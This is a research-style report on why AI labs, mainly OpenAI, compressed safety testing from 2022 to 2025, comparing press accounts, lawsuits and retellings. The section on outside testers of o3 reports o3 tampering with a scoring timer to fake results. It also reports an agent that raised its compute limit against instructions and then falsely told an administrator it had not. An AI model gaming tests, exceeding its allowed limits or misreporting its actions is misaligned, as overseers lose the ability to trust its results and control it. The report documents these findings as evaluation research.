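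Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner held up this delay as a good example in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The paper is about costly signals, statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it doesn't follow through. It classifies Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, a commitment that keeps imposing losses on the sender later, because the company gave up possible revenue.

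The paper contrasts the delay with "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". This refers mainly to OpenAI's competitors, which tried to speed up or get around their safety and ethics reviews to avoid falling behind, and the paper's example is Google's green lane. The paper also says that OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and that this is presumably why OpenAI didn't publish safety tests as detailed as those for GPT-4. Although Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, the passage on Google cites published reports, so it counts as a retelling by outside critics.

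The Reuters account makes the contrast between the two companies less clear. If its sources are right, OpenAI hurried the release that started the rush partly because of a rumor about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, though Anthropic may still have delayed the rush somewhat by waiting.

### Which rivals the accounts blame

The table classifies the accounts that give a cause. None of them marks one cause as decisive.

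| Account | Release | Event | Cause given | Rival blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and Metz, December 2022 | Google's AI products | Fast launch | Domestic rival (stated) | OpenAI |
| The New York Times, January 2023 | Google's AI products | Fast launch | Domestic rival (stated) | OpenAI |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, January 2023 | Google's and Meta's AI products | Fast launch | Domestic rival (side by side) | OpenAI |
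| Pichai, interviewed by Newton and Roose, March 2023 | Google's AI products | Fast launch | Internal cause (stated) | None |
| The New York Times, April 2023 | Bard | Compressed testing | Domestic rival (stated) | OpenAI |
| The New York Times, April 2023 | Bing chatbot | Fast launch | Unnamed competition (stated); internal cause (stated) | None |
| Bloomberg, April 2023 | Bard | Compressed testing | Domestic rival (stated); internal cause (stated) | OpenAI |
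| Roose's column, February 2023 | ChatGPT | Fast launch | Unnamed competition (stated); internal cause (stated) | None |
| Reuters, June 2026 | ChatGPT | Fast launch | Domestic rival (stated) | Anthropic |

The Inquirer's explanation has the weaker label because it includes the word "potentially". Pichai counts as a company spokesperson. Every other row lists the reporter as the speaker, because the articles usually don't make clear whether the people who explained the hurry had worked on the release.

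None of these explanations mentions a Chinese model. Roose's column mentions Baidu, the Chinese search company, but only as preparing to introduce a similar chatbot in March. Reporters could easily have mentioned China, since the idea of an AI race with it was already current. In January 2023, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* (Gordon, 2023) placed ChatGPT in a contest between the United States and China.

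The dates also make Chinese competition an unlikely cause. In early February, when The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* (2023) mentioned Baidu's plan to add a chatbot to its search engine, the plan had only been reported. By then Google had been in its "code red" for weeks, and Altman had ordered the release of ChatGPT more than two months earlier. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in mid-March, a few days before Bard opened to the public, so it could in principle have influenced Google's final decision to launch, though no source suggests this. Google also had little business to lose to Baidu because it had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010.

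## The rushed testing of GPT-4o and o1 in 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which works with text, voice and images, on May 13, 2024. Three news organizations, each with its own sources, later reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. Their accounts of the tests largely match, but they explain the hurry differently. The Washington Post wrote that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date, and did not blame a rival. The Wall Street Journal and Fortune wrote that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google.

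The Post published *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024) on July 12, and the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reprinted it. The article cites a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, and three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The Wall Street Journal's article followed on September 27. Slashdot published a summary the same day under the Journal's headline, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). On October 1, Fortune published *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), who had interviewed current and former employees and people familiar with OpenAI's operations.

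### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to the AI newsletter Obsolete, the framework focused on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented a "high" or "critical" risk on any measure. If the risks looked serious enough, the framework also called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates.

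The preparedness representative gave the Post the most detailed account of the plan. In April, the representative realized that time would be tight and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing "the moment we have the model". It arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new board that reviews the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to study the results.

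This was serious preparation, and the fallback might have kept a dangerous version away from the public. But it also protected the launch date by giving OpenAI something to release whatever the tests found. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's sources said.

The Post reported that testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Fortune's source said teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The Journal also reported 20-hour days and, according to the technology site Beebom, nine days. The one-week and nine-day figures may not conflict, since the Post was describing only the tests for catastrophic risks and Fortune referred to "safety assessments" in general. Both periods are far shorter than the six months the Financial Times later reported for GPT-4.

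Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, according to Fortune's source. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the objections of OpenAI's commercial teams, but this time she said the date couldn't change. GPT-4o is a clearer case of compressed testing than Bard because its testers explicitly asked for more time and didn't get it.

The accounts also disagree about whether the team finished. Fortune reported that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by the launch, although the team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe to release. The Journal reported that staff had no time to double-check their work and that the first results were based on incomplete data. The preparedness representative told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the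 best way to do it". The admission is somewhat more credible because the representative was otherwise defending the company.

Other testing began much earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested versions of the model from different stages of training between early March and late June. Some of this work took place after the model was public. The first red-teamers therefore had about ten weeks before launch, while the staff who tested the version meant for release had about one week. The longer period supports OpenAI's claim that it tested extensively, but reveals little about how well anyone tested the final model.

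OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Held said that OpenAI had conducted "extensive internal and external" tests to meet its White House commitments and had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The company also promised to allow more time in future. OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model, and that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o.

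The reply about readiness is hard to reconcile with the representative's account. Leaders knew in April that the testing schedule would be tight, and they planned around the launch date instead of moving it. OpenAI could answer that it had an already tested version ready, but it wanted to launch a different one. Outsiders had no way to check. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, told the Post that "we have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

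### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI initially rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, meaning how well it could change people's views or get them to act. After the launch, according to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and told colleagues that the right rating might be "high". Under OpenAI's rule, a "high" rating would have blocked the release. The Journal, citing people familiar with the project, also reported that a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards.

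OpenAI stood by the "medium" rating. It said the higher scores came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and didn't reflect the model's actual risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, which gave it "confidence in its risk assessment".

OpenAI may be right that the later test was flawed. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release. That difficulty also casts doubt on the "medium" rating, which came from a test that staff had no time to double-check. The number of users is weaker evidence, because people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot are unlikely to report it as a safety problem. Even if the later test was flawed, OpenAI had to sort out the disagreement after the launch, when the fallback version could no longer help.

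In *AI #84*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't think GPT-4o was persuasive enough to hold back, and thought it reasonable to test it less heavily than a model that advanced the frontier. But Mowshowitz objected that managers had overridden the safety process "to score a marketing win", and might do so again with a more dangerous model.

CyberScoop reported that the safety framework OpenAI revised in April 2025 no longer covers persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". He was an outsider guessing about the new policy, so his comment doesn't explain why OpenAI rushed its testing a year earlier.

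### Why the reports blame different causes

Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O, opened on May 14 (Goldman, 2024, *Google I/O shows why the search giant is sitting pretty against OpenAI*). Fortune (2024) noted on the day GPT-4o launched that the conference was a day away. The business site Verdict called the launch "a strategic release" that had overshadowed Google's event. Neither Fortune nor Verdict mentioned safety testing.

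Two months later, the Post still didn't connect the rushed tests to Google. It wrote that members of the safety team "felt pressured" to speed through the tests to meet the leaders' launch date, but didn't say why the leaders had chosen that date. It mentioned Google DeepMind only as a signatory of the White House commitments and as Strait's former employer. A reader who blames Google after reading the article is making an inference, even if it is correct.

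OpenAI rushed the testing because its executives wanted to launch GPT-4o "ahead of Google’s annual developer conference and take attention from their bigger rival", according to the Journal passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Fortune stated the connection more strongly, writing that the deadline "was largely dictated by another company: Google". According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI knew that Google planned to announce many AI features and tease a model with capabilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from those announcements and undercut any suggestion that Google was pulling ahead.

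These accounts are compatible. The Post says that leaders set a date, and the other two explain why they chose it. The classification stops where each source's explanation stops, so the Post's account goes under internal cause and the other two under domestic rival. Which article a reader relies on therefore also affects whether the remedy seems to be a change inside OpenAI or a rule that binds Google too.

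The articles probably differ because they had different purposes. The Post was asking whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises, so it only had to show that OpenAI had rushed the tests. The Journal and Fortune were trying to explain why senior people, including Murati, were leaving OpenAI, so fights over launch dates were part of their subject. The Post's sources may also not have known why executives had chosen May 13.

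There is fairly good evidence that Google affected GPT-4o's launch date. The launch came the day before Google's I/O conference, which would otherwise be quite a coincidence. The Journal also reported that Murati repeatedly delayed other products, including search and voice interaction, because she thought they weren't ready. Pressure to sell products was presumably there in those cases too, so the conference better explains why this date in particular couldn't move.

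Fortune says multiple sources confirmed parts of the timeline the Journal had already reported, but the two articles came out four days apart and may share some of those sources. Much of Fortune's detail, including the nine days and Murati's refusal, comes from one person. Google's conference also explains only when the testing had to end. Testing began when the team received the final model, and none of the three articles explains why they received it so late. If OpenAI had finished GPT-4o in early April, it could have upstaged Google and still given its testers a month.

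### o1 and the funding round

OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on September 12, 2024, though at first the public got only a less capable "preview" and a "mini" version for mathematics and coding. The model was better than earlier ones at reasoning, logic and mathematics.

Fortune was the first to report the internal argument over the launch of o1. Its source said some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many of the teams under Murati were convinced that it wasn't ready and wasn't really a product yet. Altman had pushed to release it almost as soon as training ended, and the company overruled the objections. At the start of October, the "post-training" team, which adjusts a model's answers to make them more helpful and safer, was still working on o1. OpenAI normally finishes post-training before releasing a model.

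Fortune reports that OpenAI "rushed the testing and rollout" of both models, and staff objected that o1 wasn't safe enough. But Fortune doesn't say how long o1's safety tests lasted, so o1, like Bard, only narrowly counts as a case of compressed testing. The evidence is also weaker than for GPT-4o, because the account of Altman's motive comes from one anonymous source. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba publicly acknowledged a "fierce conflict" with a colleague during o1's development, but it was about computing power, so it doesn't confirm the dispute over the release.

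According to the source, Altman insisted on speed largely to win over potential investors. OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion, and he wanted to prove that its models were still more capable than its competitors'. Beebom reported that OpenAI then raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

A funding round is an internal cause, but in this explanation it depends on competition, because investors were supposed to see that OpenAI was ahead of other labs. The labs were also competing for investment. Beebom, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI asked investors in the round not to back rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. A better model could therefore attract customers and make other labs look like worse investments.

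Still, the funding round probably explains the timing better than any rival. OpenAI was seeking money in September, and the source mentions no competing launch that it wanted to beat that month. If the company had raised the money in the spring, Altman would have had less reason to hurry in the fall. The word "largely" also indicates that investors were the main cause. This report classifies the competitors mentioned in the same sentence as unnamed competition, at the weaker level used for facts that are only placed side by side, because the source doesn't say that Altman hurried because of them.

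Competition and investor pressure may both have contributed to the rush to release GPT-4o, as with o1, but in different proportions. Kahn and colleagues say that OpenAI rushed both launches "amid intense competition with rival AI companies" and under pressure to prove its technological leadership to potential investors. They then single out Google for GPT-4o and the investors for o1. Beating Google in May could also have impressed investors, although Fortune doesn't say that this was the plan.

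OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about o1 with a statement from two members of its board's safety and security committee: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. The quoted statement doesn't address whether the funding round set the pace. OpenAI also said it disagreed with many of the article's characterizations.

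OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, published in December 2024, partly supports the committee members. On a standard test of harmful requests, an automated grader found no policy violation in 99.5% of o1-preview's answers, compared with 99% of GPT-4o's, and o1-preview did substantially better on a harder version. These are the company's own results, and they measure only how often the model violated policy when asked directly. They leave out what someone could do with the model after getting around its safeguards, which was a large part of what the Preparedness Framework was meant to test.

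Fortune (2024) reported that the system card for the full version of o1, released that December, described an earlier version of the model, because OpenAI had kept improving it during the tests. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "Roon" explained that the report was "time consuming work that has to be done in parallel with post training improvements". In that quote, Roon doesn't mention a competitor or explain why OpenAI needed to save time by doing both at once. The system card was neither late nor missing, so this case doesn't fit any of the three kinds of event, but it left outsiders with a similar gap in what they knew about the released model.

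### How the accounts classify

The table lists the original accounts and OpenAI's replies.

| Account | Release | Cause given | Decisive cause | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, July 2024 | GPT-4o | Internal cause (stated): a launch date | Only one given | Reporter |
| The Wall Street Journal, September 2024 | GPT-4o | Domestic rival (stated): Google | Only one given | Reporter |
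| Kahn and colleagues, October 2024 | GPT-4o | Domestic rival (stated): Google; unnamed competition (side by side); internal cause (side by side): investors | Domestic rival | Reporter |
| OpenAI's replies, July and October 2024 | GPT-4o | No cause given; denies cutting corners and says its own readiness sets its dates | None | Company spokesperson |
| Kahn and colleagues, October 2024 | o1 | Internal cause (stated): investors; unnamed competition (side by side) | Internal cause | Reporter |
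| Kolter and Nakasone, October 2024 | o1 | No cause given | None | Company spokesperson |

As with Bard, the reporter is the one speaking in the press accounts, though at least one of the Post's sources probably worked on the release, since that person said "we" failed. The Post also quotes former employees Jan Leike and William Saunders, but they were talking about OpenAI's approach to safety in general.

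No account in the table blames a Chinese model or any other foreign rival. Whether GPT-4o counts as a case of domestic rivalry or an internal decision depends on which article is used. Someone counting in August 2024 from the Post alone would have recorded an internal cause and no rival.

Retellings of the Post's story made the reason for the rush even less clear. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) attributed it to the May launch date, as the Post had. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* added two guesses of its own, that OpenAI was accepting risks to society for commercial success or that its managers thought the safety concerns were exaggerated. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* added OpenAI insiders' accusation that the company was "recklessly" racing for dominance.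 This could lead readers to blame competition for the GPT-4o timetable, although the Post had not.

The Journal's account also changed as others repeated it. The Journal said "executives" wanted to launch ahead of Google, but Beebom said Altman did. The Slashdot summary mentioned rushed launches and inadequate testing but left out Google, and it attributed OpenAI's troubles to its new focus on profit. Someone who read only that summary would probably have blamed OpenAI's commercial ambitions, although the article names Google as the reason for the launch date.

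Plaintiffs have since made claims about the GPT-4o launch in court, and Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on conversations with OpenAI leaders, scientists and entry-level workers around the world, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. According to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *Empire of AI*, the book argues that the data, labor, energy and money needed to build frontier models gradually eroded OpenAI's founding commitments to openness and safety. Of the five classes, this argument comes closest to an internal cause. But it covers the company's whole history and would explain a rushed launch in any month equally well, so it can't be recorded as the reason GPT-4o's testers had to finish by May 13.

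## What lawsuits say about the release of GPT-4o

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, which they amended in October, repeated as a legal claim what the press had reported, that GPT-4o's testing was rushed. Other plaintiffs, including the state of Florida, have since made the same claim. Most of the complaints compared here attribute the rush to Google, but none of those cites a source for this.

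### From a rushed test to a legal claim

In paragraph 96 of the amended complaint, the Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14. They write that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year but that Altman "moved up the launch to May 13", one day before Google's event. They add in paragraph 97 that OpenAI "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports". In paragraph 98, they allege that safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming and that Altman "personally overruled them".

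The Raines also blame investors. Paragraph 24 of their complaint names ten "John Doe" investors as defendants, using the name as a placeholder for people or firms the Raines can't yet identify. It alleges that these investors pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o early "to meet financial and/or competitive objectives". The Raines therefore blame both a domestic rival and an internal cause, without treating either as decisive.

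The rush supports the argument that OpenAI sold a product it knew it hadn't properly tested. But the October amendment made the rush less central to the case. *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), an unsigned news alert evidently from the plaintiffs' side, describes a change in legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The new theory concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The Raines allege that OpenAI published it five days before the launch and dropped an earlier rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm.

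The two theories are somewhat in tension. The Raines blame "the rushed timeline" for contradictions in the Model Spec (paragraph 105), but they also say OpenAI removed the refusal rule intentionally (paragraph 123). Both could be true, since a company can write a document in a hurry and still mean parts of it. But if OpenAI dropped the rule on purpose to keep people using ChatGPT, it might not have restored the rule even with more time for testing.

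The one-week figure also covers only the tests for catastrophic risks. Those tests weren't meant to detect the harm that the Raines allege, which concerns how the model treated a distressed teenager over several months.

The Raines have better evidence on that point, and it is newer than the 2024 press reports. In paragraph 110, they cite the GPT-5 system card from August 2025. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a category covering self-harm instructions when testers gave it one prompt at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. If the Raines are reading the system card correctly, OpenAI's main mistake was using the wrong kind of test, and another month of single-prompt testing would probably have missed the problem too.

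### Who the later complaints blame

Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions, filed amended complaints in *Brooks v. OpenAI* and *Irwin v. OpenAI* in December 2025. In June 2026, Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, filed *Lines v. OpenAI*, and Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter died by suicide, filed *Carrier v. OpenAI*. Florida's Attorney General sued the same month under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, in *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI*.

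| Complaint | Whom it blames for the hurry | Class |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine*, amended October 2025 | Google (paragraphs 12 and 96); investors (24) | Domestic rival (stated); internal cause (stated) |
| *Brooks*, amended December 2025 | Google (123) | Domestic rival (stated) |
| *Irwin*, amended December 2025 | Google (129) | Domestic rival (stated) |
| Florida Attorney General, June 2026 | Google (163) | Domestic rival (stated) |
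| *Lines*, June 2026 | "Other AI companies" (10); Google (98) | Unnamed competition (stated); domestic rival (stated) |
| *Carrier*, June 2026, introduction | "Other AI companies" (8) | Unnamed competition (stated) |

Every statement in the table comes from a plaintiff. The introduction to *Carrier* says that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market while "facing competition from other AI companies and fearing OpenAI was falling behind". *Lines* uses almost the same words in its introduction and doesn't give Google as the reason for the release date until 88 paragraphs later. A count based only on the complaints' opening pages would therefore understate how often plaintiffs blame Google.

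The complaints also share much of their text. The launch passages in *Brooks* and *Irwin* repeat *Raine* almost word for word, down to the phrase "according to reports". The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed *Brooks* and *Irwin* and also represent Lines and Carrier. Both complaints contain slips that suggest copying from other cases. One refers to Allan Brooks's loss of "her job and apartment", and the other calls Jacob Irwin "she". Florida's lawyers cite the Raines' original complaint for Adam's story and closely follow the Raines' account of the launch.

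### Whether the complaints add evidence

A complaint contains allegations, which the plaintiff hopes to prove, but it can also cite independent sources, meaning people who saw the events or records made at the time. It adds to the evidence if it cites a witness or document that earlier reports didn't have.

These complaints offer neither for the launch date. The Raines plead everything beyond their own experience "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but doesn't know firsthand. Their quotations about the testing come from the press. For example, an employee told the Post, "We basically failed at the process". Florida's lawyers take the same quotation from Futurism's retelling.

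Two details in the lawsuits go beyond the press accounts of Google's role. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI originally meant to release GPT-4o later in 2024. If true, this would be strong evidence that Google affected the date, because it would show that OpenAI changed its schedule after learning of a rival's plans. The plaintiffs also allege that Altman personally refused to give the testers more time. Fortune's source attributed that refusal to Mira Murati. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, but the plaintiffs have a reason to emphasize his role, because he is a defendant in these cases and she isn't.

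The lawyers may have spoken to insiders they don't want to identify yet. A complaint doesn't have to list its evidence, and lawyers can plead facts they reasonably expect to prove with documents they obtain later. The two details could therefore be right, but outsiders can't check them yet.

Florida's complaint has no footnotes in paragraphs 163 and 164, which cover Google and the one-week test. Florida was the plaintiff most likely to have evidence of its own, since its Attorney General states in paragraph 9 that the office investigated the matters in the complaint. The complaint also relies heavily on an April 2026 New Yorker article that drew on more than 100 interviews, but it cites the article for Altman's general conduct.

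The claim about the schedule also became firmer from one complaint to the next. The Raines wrote that OpenAI had "planned" to release GPT-4o later that year. Brooks and Irwin wrote that OpenAI had originally "scheduled" it. By June 2026, Lines alleged that OpenAI had scheduled the release for after "completing rigorous safety testing" and that Altman "scrapped that plan". Florida's lawyers similarly described the months of testing that OpenAI had planned as months that GPT-4o "required". None of them cites a new source for the stronger wording.

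The complaints also leave out the context of some evidence they take from other sources. Several repeat the preparedness representative's admission that the testing was "squeezed", but omit the same person's statement that a week was enough to complete it. In paragraph 99, Lines quotes a tester who called the cut in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The quotations come from the April 2025 Financial Times article, which appears to be about o3 rather than GPT-4o. In paragraph 102, Lines claims that Altman had "infuriated" chief scientist Ilya Sutskever by rushing launches, and cites a Bloomberg article from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out.

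All six complaints therefore retell earlier reports about why OpenAI chose May 13, and do so for a legal purpose. Counting them as original reports would make the evidence for blaming Google look stronger than it is. Two of the three original press reports on GPT-4o's testing blame Google. Adding the six complaints would raise that to at least seven of nine, without any new witness or document about the date.

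### Why plaintiffs name a rival

The plaintiffs could win a design-defect claim without proving that OpenAI hurried because of Google. Under California's rules on strict product liability, as Brooks sets them out in paragraph 149, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on why OpenAI launched GPT-4o when it did.

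Naming a rival helps the plaintiffs because it gives OpenAI a motive for shortening its tests. Without a motive, OpenAI's lawyers can describe a short test as an honest misjudgment about how much testing was needed. If Altman cut the test short to upstage Google, he appears to have chosen to put other people at risk for commercial gain. This matters because Brooks and Irwin are seeking punitive damages, which California allows for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A commercial motive also helps Florida's case, because the state's law defines unfair practices partly as "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" ones.

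Naming a specific rival and date helps the plaintiffs even more. A jury can easily understand a launch one day before a competitor's event, while "the race" is vague and can sound like an excuse for the whole industry. A Chinese rival would probably be less useful to the plaintiffs, since OpenAI could then argue that it hurried for national security reasons.

The news alert about the Raine amendment, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death*, says OpenAI cut testing short "to beat Google Gemini to market". The Wall Street Journal had reported only that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google's conference. The alert makes the motive sound more directly commercial, because it describes a race to sell a product rather than to announce one.

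The plaintiffs have an interest in blaming Google, but they could still be right. The best evidence of Google's role is still the reporting by the Journal and Fortune, which came out almost a year before the Raines sued. The people interviewed for those reports were not trying to win such a case.

### OpenAI's defense and the Musk trial

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms of use, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments concern the cause of his death, so they don't depend on why OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13.

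The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, was a better opportunity to learn about the date, because former OpenAI executives and board members testified under oath. They could describe events firsthand, and opposing lawyers could question them. The complaint in *Lines* uses some of this testimony, taken from press coverage of the trial. Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety review of a model that the complaint doesn't identify. Helen Toner testified that the board "did not know about" the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and that Altman decided to launch a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board.

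The Florida Attorney General also quotes court testimony by Tasha McCauley, another former board member, who described a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI by November 2023. All this makes it more believable that Altman would override a safety process. But Toner and McCauley described events before GPT-4o, and none of the quoted testimony explains why OpenAI chose May 13.

Murati would be an especially useful witness on that question. Ordinary company records could also settle much of it. A launch schedule from early 2024 would show whether OpenAI had planned a later release, and messages from April might show who changed the schedule and whether they mentioned Google. If the plaintiffs obtain such records and make them public, the records should count as an original source, even though the complaints don't.

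## OpenAI's shorter testing windows since 2025

After the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give its testers more time. Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to test the company's new models. In December 2025, OpenAI rushed out another model after Google released Gemini 3. But in 2026, it paused one model and canceled the launch of another over safety concerns.

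### The Financial Times report on o3

The Financial Times article is behind a paywall, but JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reproduces one of the fullest retellings, which ZDNET published on April 14. According to ZDNET, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take "several months". They had spent six months testing GPT-4 and found some worrying capabilities only after two months.

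OpenAI was expected to release o3 the following week, and the sources said this left less than a week for testing. They also said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person who was testing o3 at the time.

The sources also complained that OpenAI gave testers less advanced versions of its models than the ones it later released, and that it sometimes cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new model. As an example of the second problem, The Decoder cites the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model that came out before o3. The report said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model. More days of testing wouldn't have fixed this unless OpenAI had also decided to run the test.

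OpenAI defended its testing as fast and thorough. When Obsolete asked about the article, a spokesperson pointed to the newly revised Preparedness Framework, called OpenAI's safety practices "really rigorous" and suggested that the criticism wasn't "very fair". In these replies, OpenAI didn't dispute the number of days spent on testing.

By the reported figures, OpenAI clearly shortened its testing for o3, but the comparison with GPT-4 makes the change look more recent than it was. In May 2024, OpenAI had already limited its own tests of GPT-4o's catastrophic risks to about a week. Testing time had therefore begun to fall from months to days at least eleven months before the article on o3, so events in 2025 can't fully explain the change.

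### What outside testers wrote about o3

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds", according to an extract from TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task. Testers usually have to try several to find out how much a model can do, so a hurried evaluation tends to underestimate it. METR said it expected higher scores with more effort.

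The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which OpenAI published when it released the models that April, says METR's work lasted 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints. The Financial Times reported "under a week", but the two figures may describe different testers or different versions of the model. OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates, so a tester could have had two weeks with a checkpoint and then only a few days with the version OpenAI meant to release.

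In the time it had, METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that last about an hour and a half with 50% reliability, more than any other public model could do and more than past trends had suggested. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of task attempts. In one task, METR asked o3 to speed up a piece of code, and in 5 of 24 experiments o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

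Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave an AI agent 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500 and, when an administrator asked about it, falsely said it had stayed within the original limit. Neither Apollo nor METR thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe. METR said it hadn't noticed o3 deliberately underperforming, but might not have been able to tell from the model's outputs.

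These findings show that even a short test can turn up serious problems, but not what the testers missed. METR also said that testing a model's capabilities just before release isn't enough to manage its risks, and the system card mentions testing during development as one possible improvement. More time for testing before release would therefore have addressed only part of METR's concern.

METR's remarks support the claim that testing was short, and unlike the remarks in the Financial Times, they aren't anonymous. But METR didn't say why OpenAI had allowed so little time, so this report lists its account under "no cause given". The evidence for blaming a rival comes only from the Financial Times.

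### How DeepSeek got into the story

Retellings of the newspaper's report differ on which rival it blamed. The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* name Google, Meta and xAI. ZDNET and TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) instead mention open-weight models from competitors such as DeepSeek. The financial news article *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) mentions "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek", while Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* refers only to "rival labs".

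| Retelling | Rivals mentioned | Who gives the explanation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Meta, Google, xAI | The newspaper's sources | Domestic rival (stated) |
| City AM | Google, Meta, xAI | City AM | Domestic rival (side by side) |
| *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* | DeepSeek | The article's writer | Foreign rival (side by side) |
| ZDNET | DeepSeek | The newspaper's sources | Unnamed competition (stated); foreign rival (side by side) |
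| TechBriefly | DeepSeek | No one in particular | Foreign rival (stated) |
| The Digital Speaker | Meta, Google, DeepSeek, xAI | The Digital Speaker | Domestic rival (stated); foreign rival (stated) |
| Windows Central | None | Windows Central | Unnamed competition (stated) |

The dates suggest how DeepSeek may have entered the story. On April 11, the financial news article credited the newspaper with the facts about testing, then added as its own background that the report came as OpenAI was trying to "maintain its competitive edge, especially amid heightened competition" from Chinese companies. On April 14, ZDNET used strikingly similar wording, writing that OpenAI was hurrying to "maintain a competitive edge, especially as" rivals like DeepSeek gained ground with open-weight models, but it credited this explanation to the newspaper's sources, who knew about the tests. On April 16, TechBriefly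 repeated ZDNET's explanation almost word for word, but wrote "in the face of competition" where ZDNET had only "as", and did not credit the sources.

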